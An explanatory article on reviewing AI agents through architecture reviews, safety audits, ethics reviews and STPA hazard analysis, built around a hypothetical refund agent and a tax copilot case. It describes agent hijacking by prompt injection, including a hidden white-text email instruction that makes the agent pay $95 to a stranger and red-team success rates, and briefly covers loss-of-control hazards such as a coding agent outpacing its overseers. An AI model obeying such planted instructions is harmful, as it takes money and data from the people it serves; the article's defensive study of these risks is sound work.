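# Expert review of AI agents: architecture reviews, safety audits and ethics reviews

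## What an expert review of an AI agent is

In an expert review of an AI agent, people with relevant knowledge examine the agent's design, its behaviour, its developer's safety claims or its effects on others, and reach a reasoned judgement. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools, with limited human direction. An architecture review examines whether the agent's design can meet its goals safely. A safety audit checks the developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. An ethics review covers whether anyone should build or use the system, and on what conditions. Developers also score agents with automated tests, which cost less than expert review and address narrower questions.

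### What an agent adds to a model

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments" and ranks systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At a higher level, the model chooses a tool and its inputs, and above that it also decides whether to continue and which step to take next. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

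For example, a software company might build a refund agent on another company's model and sell it to an online shop. The agent would read customer mail, look up orders and pay refunds of up to 100 dollars, while shop staff would handle anything larger. It would be a multi-step agent on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the developer fixes which functions exist and the model determines which to use, when and how. Such products are on the market. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, lists six that, once deployed, can start work in response to an event such as a new email and run with no person involved.

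*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for evaluating agent designs and describes most of the parts that surround the model. Permissions should be listed separately.

- Goals: what the agent is to achieve, usually in broad terms that it must break into smaller tasks as it runs. The refund agent's goal is to settle refund requests promptly and within the shop's returns policy.
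- Planning: the choice and order of steps, which the agent may revise after feedback. For one mail the plan might be to find the order, check the return, pay and reply.
- Memory: short-term memory holds the current working material, and the amount of text the model can take in at once limits it. Long-term memory stores past events and knowledge. The refund agent keeps the present mail thread in the former and notes on each customer's earlier requests in the latter.
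- Tools: the software through which the agent acts. This one has four, to read mail, search orders, pay refunds and send replies.
- Permissions: what each tool may touch. The agent can read every order and pay up to 100 dollars a time, but it cannot alter prices or customer accounts.
- Other agents: the courier company runs an agent of its own, which answers questions about parcels.
- Guardrails: components that check, limit or block what the agent takes in or does. One guardrail compares each refund with the limit, and another scans incoming mail for known attack phrases.
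- Logs: the record of every mail, plan, tool call and payment.

A safety score for the model covers only one component of the agent. Even if the model refuses nearly every harmful request in a published test, the shop still does not know whether the payment tool accepts any bank account as a destination, or whether a false note in long-term memory will affect next month's refunds. Staufer and colleagues argue that safety-critical behaviour emerges from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model, and they warn that documenting only the model may give regulators and buyers false assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading AI companies, calls it an abstraction error to examine a part in isolation and treat the result as sufficient to judge the whole.

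Public documentation makes the mistake easy to make. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents specific to the agent for only four of their 30 products, and they found no internal safety results for 25. They worked from public information up to the end of 2025, and only four developers sent substantive comments. Some companies have probably tested more than they publish, but unpublished tests don't help a buyer much. Divided control adds to the difficulty, because a company that supplies an agent-building platform cannot anticipate every use, and the business that configures the agent cannot inspect the underlying model. Three companies are involved in the refund agent, and quite possibly none of them has examined all of it.

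The choice of model still matters. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a contest in which over 400 people tried to take control of agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read. They made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not uniformly more robust. A shop therefore has good reason to ask for the model's score, though the score is not enough on its own.

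### Review, audit, evaluation and red teaming

People use "review" and "audit" loosely, but software engineering defines them more clearly. IEEE (2008), the engineers' professional body, set out five types in its standard for software reviews and audits: management reviews, technical reviews, inspections, walk-throughs and audits. It made the standard inactive in 2019, but the distinction between a peer review and an audit remains useful. In a peer review, colleagues read the technical content and ask whether the work is sound and how to improve it. In an audit, people independent of the development organisation check a product or process against existing criteria, such as a specification, a contract or a law. The two can reach different conclusions about the same design, because a clumsy design may break no rule and a design that every engineer on the project likes may breach one.

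*Frontier AI Auditing* defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. For example, measuring how often the refund agent pays the right sum is an evaluation, and confirming from bank records that no refund exceeded 100 dollars is a verification. An audit might include both, as well as a check on whether the software company investigates complaints as its policy requires. Review is the broadest term and covers any reasoned expert judgement on evidence, including audits.

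In red teaming, people play the attacker to find failures, and any kind of review can use the resulting evidence. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes an example. In agent hijacking, someone places malicious instructions in an email, file or website so that an agent that reads it carries out the attacker's task. This works because current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces with tools. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using one sample of tasks, and tried them on other tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

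The model is two years old, and the percentages are out of date. The reason for the jump still applies, because real attackers also adapt to the system they are attacking.

Both percentages are automated metrics, meaning that a program or a judging model computes them. Each AgentDojo scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one, and the attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent completes the malicious task. Human experts invented the attacks and a program counted the successes, so expert work and automated scoring overlap in practice.

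### The three kinds of review compared

| | Architecture review | Safety audit | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Can this design meet its goals safely? | Are the developer's safety claims true, and do its practices meet the criteria? | Should anyone build or use this system, and on what conditions? |
| Material examined | Design documents, guardrails, data from operation, discussions with the project team | Test results, access to the system, logs, internal records, staff interviews | Intended use, degree of autonomy, evidence of benefits and harms, views of affected people |
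| Criterion | Requirements for quality and guardrails | The developer's own claims, laws, standards, good practice | Values such as safety, privacy and equity, and who bears the harm |
| Typical reviewer | The project's architects or outside architecture experts | A qualified auditor independent of the developer | Ethicists, subject experts and representatives of affected people |
| Output | Analysis of trade-offs, list of risks, recommended changes | Report with scope, conclusions, level of assurance and remedies | Advice to proceed, to proceed on conditions or to stop |

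The architecture column follows the method of Lu and colleagues, in which reviewers test a design against concrete events, each with a required response. They intend the method for use early in a project, before deployment and again afterwards, because an agent's memory, workflows and choice of tools can change while it runs. They also expect outside experts to use it for regulatory compliance, which overlaps with auditing. All three kinds of reviewer might read the same log, but to answer different questions.

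For safety audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* lists possible evidence, including direct queries to the model, system prompts, compute records, board minutes and casual conversations with employees. It also grades how far outsiders can trust the result. Its proposals cover the companies that develop the most capable models, not firms that only deploy them. But it says an audit of a firm further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model or system that firm builds on. An auditor of the refund agent would face this problem, because the software company cannot open another company's model for inspection.

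Ethics reviews have the least settled procedure. Mitchell and colleagues ask, for each value, how the risks and benefits change as people cede more control. In customer support, for example, an agent has no bad moods and may treat customers more evenly than tired staff would, but identical treatment can disadvantage people who need more help. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) makes a similar analysis and points out that an agent given access to a bank account to buy things for its user could also drain the account. Both works draw their values from research and product marketing, and neither measures how often the harms occur. A reviewer of the refund agent can use them to decide what to ask, but will get much less help from them in finding the answers.

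### First-, second- and third-party review

Reviews also differ by who performs them, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) gives the conventional terms. In a first-party audit, a company reviews its own product, as when the refund agent's developer has its own architects examine the design. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone it hires, does the review. For example, the shop might hire a consultant to check the agent against the purchase agreement. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged for that purpose does the review, typically against standards fixed in advance, as when an assurance firm examines the refund agent against a published security standard.

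Other writers define second-party and third-party auditors differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) counts a different team in the same organisation as second party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts consultancies under contract to the developer as second party and only organisations with no such contract as third party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls hired outsiders external auditors. Its third-party auditors include journalists and non-profits, whose work *Outsider Oversight* says is not conventionally considered auditing.

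When a sales brochure advertises a third-party audit, the developer may or may not have chosen and paid the auditor. It seems most practical to call a reviewer third-party when its organisation is separate from both the developer and the buyer, and to state separately who paid, because payment can affect independence. Public evidence of outside scrutiny is scarce on any definition. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for three of the 30 agents they studied.

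### One fault in the refund agent

An AI agent receives an email asking when a parcel will arrive. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background below the signature, to refund $95 for a different order to a bank account given in the email. The agent answers the parcel question correctly but also pays the $95.

An architecture reviewer could find this fault before any thief did. Text from strangers enters the same input as the shop's instructions, the model can call the payment tool, the tool accepts any account number, and the guardrail on payments checks only the amount. The reviewer would report that any sender may be able to trigger a payment below the limit. The reviewer could sensibly recommend that the tool return money only to the card that paid for the order, and only once the order record shows a returned item. That protection holds even when hidden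 text steers the model. The reviewer cannot tell from the diagram how often such emails would succeed.

The safety auditor starts from a claim, such as the software company's assurance to buyers that the agent pays only refunds the returns policy permits. The auditor takes a sample of payments from the log and matches them with returned goods. A payment without a return disproves the claim. If every sampled payment matches a return, the auditor still asks how the company tested the agent. If the company tried only well-known attack phrases, the claim lacks support, even if no one has stolen money yet. The finding then concerns the company's testing as well as the agent.

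An ethics reviewer considers who bears the loss. The shop loses 95 dollars. The customer whose order now shows a refund may have trouble claiming a genuine one, and if the company responds with a stricter mail filter, honest people with oddly worded requests will wait longer. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) presents a test of web agents that sorts attacks by the party they harm. Across 3,168 attacked runs on four agent configurations, attacks on sellers were the most likely to succeed and the most disruptive, and one hijacked run typically harmed more than one party. Those agents worked on websites, so the rates do not transfer to a mail agent, but an attack on a mail agent would plausibly also harm several parties. The reviewer might advise having a person approve any refund to a new account and giving customers a simple way to reach staff and dispute a decision.

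A pass-rate test that checks whether the agent answered each customer's question would record a pass for the parcel question, because the answer was correct. *Who Pays the Price?* reports the same pattern in attacks on users, which often succeeded while the agent completed the user's task without disruption. Checking task completion would not reveal these attacks.

An attack test would detect the theft if someone had included payments to outside accounts. Even then, the average success rate can mislead. In CAISI's experiments, it was 57% across five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. It rose to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times, and a thief can send the shop 25 emails for almost nothing. Once the case is in the test set, though, the software company can run it again after every change to the model or the instructions,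 for much less than another review would cost.

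## Reviewing an agent's architecture against scenarios

AgentArcEval, Lu and colleagues' method for reviewing agent designs, adapts the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), an older procedure for reviewing ordinary software. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed ATAM in the late 1990s, and Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) describe it in full in *ATAM*. Reviewers write down concrete events that a system must handle, ask its architect to trace each event through the design, and record where the design might fail. They can do this before anyone writes the software.

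### From business goals to ranked scenarios

ATAM has nine steps. In the first three, the lead reviewer explains the method, the project manager presents the business goals, and the architect presents the design. The architect then names the main design approaches, such as keeping a backup processor.

In the fifth step, the reviewers, the architects and the customer's representatives build a utility tree, which turns broad goals into specific ones. The top of the tree is "utility", the overall goodness of the system. The levels below are quality attributes such as performance and security, then narrower concerns within each attribute, and finally scenarios. A scenario is a short statement of an event and the response it requires. Kazman and colleagues reject requirements such as "the architecture shall be modifiable and robust" because no evidence could refute them.

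The participants rate each scenario twice, once for its importance to the system's success and once for how hard they expect it to be to achieve. They use only high, medium and low, since Kazman and colleagues found that people could not make finer distinctions reliably. A utility tree for the refund agent might include these four scenarios:

- Security: an email carries a hidden instruction to pay an outside account, and no money leaves the shop. Importance high, difficulty high.
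- Availability: the order database goes down for an hour, and the agent holds refund requests until it returns. Importance high, difficulty medium.
- Modifiability: the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, and the developer puts the new rule into force within a day. Importance medium, difficulty medium.
- Performance: during the January rush, the agent answers 95% of refund requests within ten minutes. Importance medium, difficulty low.

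In the sixth step, the reviewers focus on the highest-rated scenarios. The architect identifies the components involved in each, while the reviewers ask questions. For the hidden instruction scenario, they would ask what checks the destination account, whether the model's request triggers the payment directly, and how staff would learn of a theft.

A larger group, including testers, users and maintainers, then joins to brainstorm scenarios, among them changes they expect and extreme cases meant to expose the limits of the design. Each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios, rounded up, so 18 scenarios give everyone six votes. The reviewers compare the winning scenarios with the utility tree. If the shop's complaints staff vote for a scenario about wrongly refused refunds and the architects' tree has none, the architects have overlooked an area of concern. The reviewers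 analyse the winning scenarios as before and present the results in the ninth step.

### Risks, non-risks, sensitivity points and tradeoff points

ATAM sorts what the reviewers find into four categories.

- A risk is a design decision that may cause trouble, or an important decision that nobody has made yet. The payment tool accepts any account number, which is a risk of the former kind. If the team has not decided what happens when two emails claim a refund for one order, that is a risk too.
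- A non-risk is a sound decision, recorded with the assumptions it rests on. Suppose the developer restricts refunds to the card that paid for the order. This is safe as long as the agent cannot change the card on record. If a later version lets the agent update customers' payment details, the reviewers have to look at the decision again.
- A sensitivity point is a property of the design on which some quality critically depends. The 100-dollar limit is one, because it determines how much a single fraudulent email can cost.
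- A tradeoff point is a property on which more than one quality depends. Raising the limit to 300 dollars would spare staff work and get customers their money sooner, but it would also triple the possible loss per theft. So the limit is a tradeoff point as well.

By the end, the reviewers should have classified every sensitivity point and tradeoff point as a risk or a non-risk. The classification depends on the value chosen. A shop that checks its payments every evening may accept a limit of 100 dollars but probably not one of 5,000 dollars.

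Kazman and colleagues say the aim of ATAM is to learn which decisions affect which qualities. Proposing remedies is optional. They do not claim that ATAM predicts how a system will perform, which they say would be impossible early in a design, when too little information exists. Reviewers could therefore use an ATAM report to warn the shop about the payment tool without estimating how many thefts to expect.

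### What a review costs

*Analyzing Architectures*, part of a textbook on software architecture, estimates that an ATAM review takes about 36 staff-days for the evaluation team alone. Teaching slides by Bass, Clements and Kazman advise enlisting 12 to 15 other participants for a large, business-critical system. Kazman and colleagues' sample agenda has one day of meetings with a small group, a break of several weeks, and two more days with the larger group. If 12 to 15 people attend those two days, they add 24 to 30 staff-days, for a total of 60 to 66, or about 12 to 13 person-weeks, excluding preparation.

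The main evidence that reviews are worth the expense comes from the telephone company AT&T, which carried out about 300 full architecture reviews of its own. According to *Analyzing Architectures*, the reviews took 70 staff-days on average, and project managers reported savings of about 10% of project costs. On those figures, a review breaks even on a project of 700 staff-days. However, the savings are the managers' estimates, and nobody can observe what the same project would have cost without a review.

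The textbook warns that such reviews may not be cost-effective for small projects, and the refund agent is probably a small project. Its developer could still run a reduced version. Kazman and colleagues say that two reviewers and two or three project members typically build the utility tree, and that the first day is a small version of the whole process. Five people for one day would take one person-week. This version would omit the wider group's vote, so the developer should include someone from the shop's complaints desk among the five. *Agents as Architecture Evaluators* (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026) also gives cost as the reason for having AI agents run ATAM.

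### Why agents strain the method

ATAM relies on the architect to say which components will handle an event, and in what order. An agent often decides this while it runs and may put together a different workflow for every request, so no diagram shows every path. When one customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the refund agent looks up the order and pays the refund. When another writes that a parcel is late and that she is moving house on Friday, the agent may question the courier's agent, reply, wait and then decide about a refund.

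Lu and colleagues conclude that reviewers should examine how well the design handles vague goals and uncertainty, as well as whether it meets preset requirements. Reviewers can also concentrate on the components that an agent has to use whatever plan it follows. The refund agent can make payments only through the payment tool, so a check inside that tool applies even to plans that nobody foresaw.

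Agents also make tradeoffs that architects used to settle. The refund agent might refund a 12-dollar mug without asking for its return, which costs the shop a little money but saves the customer a trip. The agent makes that choice within limits the architect set. For this reason, Lu and colleagues treat the design of guardrails as the main point of architectural control. Their examples include caps on computing cost, ethical constraints and fallback behaviour.

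Finally, agents keep changing as they run, so a risk assessment can go out of date without a new software release. ATAM partly allows for this, since a non-risk remains one only while its assumptions hold. But with ordinary software, an engineer usually changes the assumption and has a chance to notice. The refund agent could gradually learn from its memory that a certain kind of complaint always deserves payment, without anyone having decided that it should. The reviewers therefore need monitoring to detect such changes and an agreed time for another review.

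ATAM seems useful for reviewing agents, despite some limits. Its scenarios, ratings and tradeoff points still apply, but it is weaker where it traces fixed paths and assumes that one review will remain valid for long.

### How AgentArcEval adapts it

Lu and colleagues drew on their own agent projects and on 119 published studies of architecture evaluation, and concluded that no existing method suited agents without changes. Kazman, who helped create ATAM, is one of the nine authors.

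A project's own architects can use the method early to refine the main decisions before the company commits much money. In later reviews, outside experts can join them or work independently. The developer can also build continuous risk assessment into the agent, although Lu and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating and adapting an architecture after deployment is expensive.

Reviewers need a description of the agent's goals, the design documents, the relevant laws and policies, a catalogue of general scenarios, and the views of the people involved. If the agent is already running, they also collect data from its operation. Documents are often incomplete, so the method has the reviewers question the project team to fill the gaps. The review then goes as follows:

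1. Clarify the agent's goals with the project team.
2. Review the laws, standards and policies that apply.
3. Define the required qualities and guardrails, with a metric for each.
4. Examine the present architecture.
5. Write scenarios for this particular agent.
6. Rank them by importance, potential impact and relevance to the goals.
7. Analyse how well the design handles them, and record tradeoffs and risks.
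8. Recommend improvements.
9. Monitor the running agent for new or changed risks.
10. Update and re-rank the scenarios, then repeat the analysis where necessary.

The last two steps continue for as long as the agent runs. The other main additions to ATAM are the review of laws and the explicit guardrail requirements.

The catalogue has one general scenario for each of eleven qualities: accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability. Observability means that staff can see what the agent is doing, and contestability means that people can challenge its decisions. Lu and colleagues included a scenario only if the situation had occurred in a deployed agent and fitted a six-part template. Applied to the hidden instruction, the template looks like this:

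- Source, the person or thing that causes the event: an unknown sender.
- Stimulus, the event itself: an email that asks about a parcel and contains a hidden instruction to pay 95 dollars to an outside account.
- Environment, the conditions at the time: a busy Saturday with no staff watching the agent.
- Artefact, the parts of the agent affected: mail input, planning and the payment tool.
- Response, what the agent should do: answer the parcel question, pay nothing, log the attempt and alert staff.
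- Measure, how to judge the response: no payment to an outside account in 1,000 varied attack emails, and an alert within five minutes of each attempt.

Choosing the measure takes the most care. For security, the catalogue's general scenario suggests measuring how long it takes to detect a vulnerability and to recover from a successful attack. An agent could do well on both and still lose 95 dollars to every thief. A shop should also measure whether money left its account, and it can add this measure because Lu and colleagues offer the catalogue as a baseline for teams to extend.

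### The Luna tax copilot

Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant made by a company called Empathetic AI. Luna gives Australian tax professionals recommendations with references to the Australian Taxation Office's legal database. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received relevant passages from a stored copy of legislation and private rulings on how the law applies in practice.

The reviewers first agreed on Luna's purpose with its architects, developers and product managers. They then selected seven relevant guardrails from Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, including human oversight, record-keeping and a way for affected people to challenge outcomes. They chose the seven of the catalogue's eleven qualities that they and the project team considered most critical, and wrote one scenario for each.

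| Quality and priority | Target | Original design | Change after the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, high | 95% accuracy in giving relevant responses; 95% correct references | Topic classifier, prompt template, references to rulings | User profiles, planned order of search, smaller units of stored text, re-ranking of search results |
| Adaptability, medium | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | No support | Memory that stores feedback and refines user profiles |
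| Efficiency, medium | Under one second for questions already answered | No support | Search of memory for earlier answers |
| Transparency, high | 95% of users understand the explanation; 95% correct references | Reasoning included with each recommendation | Detailed list of legal sources and the model's version |
| Observability, medium | Log 100% of queries, responses and feedback | No support | Logging and monitoring layer across all components |
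| Contestability, high | Review and resolve every challenge within 48 hours | Users could score answers and comment | Memory that also tracks how each challenge is resolved |
| Privacy, high | Filter 99% of sensitive data | Filter on the user's prompt only | Guardrails on all components |

Privacy is the clearest example of a fault that a test of one component would miss. Luna removed private information from the user's prompt, and this filter might have passed a test on its own. But sensitive information could also appear in other components' inputs or outputs, including the final answer. The reviewers found this by following the data through the whole design, and extended the protection to every component.

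To improve accuracy, the reviewers changed how Luna stored private rulings. It had stored the full web page of each ruling as a single item, so text unrelated to a user's question could weaken the search match. The reviewers had each question on a page stored separately instead. They also added a component that uses a language model to reorder search results by relevance, and accepted the extra delay and cost. They rejected sending several versions of each prompt to the model because the additional calls would cost too much. They also decided against a knowledge graph, a database that records how facts are related, because updating it every week would be expensive. A record of these reasons will help whoever has to revisit the decisions.

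Three of the seven qualities had no support in the original design. Omissions were also common in earlier reviews of ordinary software. *Risk Themes Discovered Through Architecture Evaluations* (Bass, Nord and colleagues, 2006) analysed the reports of 18 ATAM reviews, which contained 99 groups of related risks. About twice as many groups arose from something the project had failed to do as from something it had done badly. The paper also found no relationship between a system's type or stated goals and the risks that reviewers discovered. With only 18 systems, 12 of them for the US Department of Defense, the analysis could easily have missed a weak relationship. Even so, the result is a reason not to use the findings on one agent as a checklist for another.

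The Luna team left out four qualities: security, fairness, availability and safety. Leaving out security is hard to defend for a product that handles taxpayers' data, especially as the first guardrail the reviewers took from the Australian standard includes protecting the AI system. A refund agent reviewed against the same seven qualities might end up with excellent logs and a well-organised memory but a payment tool that still accepted any account. Scenario reviews depend heavily on which scenarios the participants think of and keep, so it is worth adding hazard analysis and threat modelling, which search a design for harm more systematically.

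### Stored answers and changed law

To make Luna faster, the reviewers had it search its memory for similar questions before writing a new answer. If it finds one, it returns the earlier answer instead of making further calls to the model. Tax law changes, though, so a stored answer may no longer be correct. Lu and colleagues therefore require Luna to verify that a stored answer agrees with the latest legal information before returning it. They do not describe how this check works, although it is most of the difficulty.

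Suppose a tax adviser asks in May about deductions for a client's car, and Luna has a stored answer from March that cites two rulings. Without a check, Luna would answer almost instantly but might be wrong. A quick check of the two cited rulings could confirm that neither has changed, but it would miss a third ruling published in April. A more thorough check would repeat the search of the legal database and reuse the answer only if the same rulings came back unchanged. That would catch the new ruling, but each question would need a search, and the answer might take longer than a second.

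The depth of the check is what ATAM calls a tradeoff point, because it affects both speed and accuracy. Repeating the search looks like the best option, since Luna would still not have to write a new answer. For a tax adviser, an extra second matters much less than an outdated rule. If tests showed that the search made Luna miss the one-second target, the team would do better to relax the target than to weaken the check.

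Even a checked answer is only as current as Luna's copy of the law. The team chose to collect private rulings weekly instead of daily to save money, so even a new answer may rely on week-old rulings. It collected legislation only once because no updates had followed. An ATAM reviewer would record that decision as a non-risk based on an assumption that could fail the next time parliament amends a tax act. Regularly checking for new legislation would cheaply remove the problem.

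Checking the law also cannot detect when Luna reuses an answer for the wrong client. Two questions about car deductions can look alike even though one client uses the car only for work and the other also drives it at weekends. A loose standard of similarity makes Luna faster and cheaper, but raises the chance that it gives one client advice meant for the other. If the stored answer contains details of the first client, reusing it also creates a privacy problem. The memory component was meant to improve adaptability, efficiency and contestability, so once the reviewers had added it, they would have good reason to examine it again for privacy.

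### How strong the evidence is

The percentages in the Luna case are targets drawn from the project's requirements and governance needs. Lu and colleagues report no measurements against them, so readers can't tell whether Luna gave accurate answers 95% of the time, either before or after the review. Filtering 99% of sensitive data would still let through one sensitive item in every 100, which may be too many for tax records. The adaptability target counts only valid feedback, so somebody has to decide which user corrections are valid before Luna learns from them.

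The reviewers assessed the revised design by reasoning about each scenario, which is normal for ATAM and unavoidable when the system does not exist yet. But Luna already existed, so comparing the old and new versions on the same tax questions would have shown whether the changes helped. The team planned to collect suitable questions and certified replies from the Tax Office's public forum, along with further answers from experts. The staff time for the review is also missing from the case, so a company cannot weigh the benefits against the time required.

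Independence is also a problem, because the people who devised the method applied it themselves, and two of the nine authors work for Empathetic AI. Their closeness to the product probably helped them understand it, and they had little reason to invent faults in it, but they did have an interest in reporting that the method was useful. They also developed AgentArcEval partly from work on a tax copilot. If that copilot was Luna, the catalogue was likely to fit the case well, and the good fit is little evidence of how the method would work on a different kind of agent.

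The case shows only that a structured review led a real team to notice missing components and write down its reasons for adding them. It does not show that AgentArcEval finds more problems than plain ATAM would, or more than an experienced engineer could find in an afternoon. In October 2025, Lu and colleagues wrote that they were applying the method to other agents and would report comparative results. The most informative comparison would have separate teams review the same agent, one with ATAM and one with AgentArcEval, and then check both lists of risks against the faults that appeared in operation.

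## Tracing hazards and attacks through an agent's design

Two methods derive harmful events from an agent's design, whereas ATAM relies on participants to think of them. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts take each command that one part of a system can give another and work out when it would do harm. Engineers use STPA on aircraft, cars and railways. In threat modelling, a method from computer security, reviewers trace how an attacker's input could travel through a system and what it could cause. STPA also covers harm without an attacker, such as a refund that the agent pays twice because a confirmation went missing.

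### STPA on the "pay refund" command

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the analysis into four steps. First, stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, meaning harm to anything they value. Three losses are enough for the refund agent: the shop loses money, a customer does not receive money the shop owes, or a stranger learns a customer's personal details.

The analysts then identify hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions outside it are at their worst. The system includes whatever its designers can influence, so the agent, its tools and the shop's staff are inside it, while the bank and the people who send emails are outside. Three hazards follow from the losses:

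- H1: the shop pays a refund that its returns policy does not permit.
- H2: a valid refund stays unpaid after the promised date.
- H3: a customer's details reach someone with no right to them.

Hidden text in an email could cause H1, but it isn't a hazard in this sense. Money leaving the shop isn't a hazard either, because the shop has to pay refunds to do its job. Analysts restate each hazard as a safety constraint that forbids it, such as "the shop must pay only refunds that its policy permits". They add another for when prevention fails, which requires staff to detect any wrong refund and limit the loss. Neither constraint names a solution, because choosing one early could rule out a better one.

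The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back. The shop's manager sets the refund limit and can pause the agent. The agent commands the payment tool, which moves the money. Order records, warehouse scans and payment confirmations come back. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. The agent's picture includes whether the customer has sent the lamp back. If the warehouse scan goes only to the accounts department, the diagram shows that the agent has only the customer's word for this.

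In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe in four ways. For each unsafe control action, the analysts record the controller, which of the four types it is, the command, the circumstances and the hazard.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not pay although the warehouse has recorded a valid return | H2 | Staff get an alert when a valid return stays unpaid for three days |
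| Given | The agent pays to a card or account that did not pay for the order | H1 | The payment tool refuses any other destination |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays after the customer's bank has already reversed the charge | H1 | The payment tool checks for a reversed charge first |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | During a product recall, the agent stops halfway through 400 refunds | H2 | The payment tool keeps a list of unpaid customers until it is empty |

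The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, so a single refund cannot be unsafe in that way. In a software example from the STAMP Workshop (2026), a meeting of STPA users, an engineer stops the rollback of a faulty release before it finishes, so part of the service keeps running the faulty version.

The fourth step is to find causal scenarios, which are the reasons an unsafe action or a hazard might occur. Analysts work through the control loop and consider four possibilities.

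- The agent has the right information but makes the wrong decision. The order record shows no return, but the agent follows an instruction in the email and pays.
- The agent has the wrong information. Someone in the warehouse scans the wrong label, and the record shows a return that never happened.
- The agent gives the right command, but it doesn't get through. The payment tool is offline when the agent orders a valid refund.
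- The command gets through, but the result is not the expected one. The customer has closed the card account, and the bank sends the money back.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer acts on wrong information. The lander's legs vibrate as they unfold, the vibration produces a touchdown signal, and the computer disables the thrusters in mid-air. The lander crashes, even though every part may have worked as its designers intended.

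Separating the scenarios is useful because they need different remedies. Restricting refunds to the original card doesn't address the mistaken scan, because the money goes to the real customer, who still has the lamp. To address that error, the tool could require the scanned label to match the order.

The work grows quickly with the size of the system. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The refund agent's developer could sensibly start with the payment command alone, which gives at most 16 combinations of type and cause.

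### Studies of STPA on language-model agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent working inside an AI company. They based a generic company on public documents and modelled three controllers: the agent, a software engineer and a safety team. They found eight hazards, including permissions that exceed the task, code that enters the company's systems without independent checks, and an agent that works faster than its overseers can respond. A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a second copy of the model grouped them into roughly 30 general patterns.

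One of the unsafe control actions that Carlucci and colleagues identify is a shutdown order that comes too late. The safety team may have recognised the danger but waited for approval, or the alert may have sat in a queue. Testing the model would not reveal this fault, because it lies in the company's procedures. However, they did not check whether any of their scenarios occur in practice, and they warn that using a language model to help may have skewed which ones they considered.

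Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, went from hazards to rules that software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why, which reveals the appointment. No one attacked the agent, and each tool did what it should. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from this case, that emails must omit private details and that everyone invited must hear about a change. They then sort the agent's possible actions into four groups, which would look like this for the refund agent:

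- Block: a payment to any card except the one that paid for the order.
- Require: a notice to the customer after every refund.
- Allow: a refund of up to 100 dollars for an item that the warehouse has received.
- Confirm with staff: a refund for a broken item that the customer still has.

Separate software would check each tool call against these rules before it ran, so nothing the agent wrote could override them. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search for violations. The program quickly found ways for private data to leak without the rules, but found none with them in any sequence of steps up to a set length. This result applies only to the model, since they left the software for a real agent to later work. It also depends on correct labels. If a tool labels a home address as public, the rule against sending private data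 will not stop the agent from sending it.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) concludes that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured analysis may miss. It also cites a Google pilot on ordinary software, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. The engineers judged that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented those incidents, but an important defect is easier to recognise after it has caused an incident. None of the three agent studies measured whether a deployed agent became safer, so the case for STPA rests mostly on its logic and its record in other industries.

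Reviewers who use a language model for the analysis also need to examine that tool. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found hazards including unlogged model calls and unnoticed changes of model version. Either could leave a reviewer unable to explain where a finding came from.

### Threat modelling

Reviewers start a threat model with a diagram of the data flows. In the refund agent, customer mail, order records, stored notes and messages from the courier's agent flow into the model. Payment requests, replies and new notes flow out. The reviewers then mark trust boundaries, where data crosses between parts of the system with different privileges.

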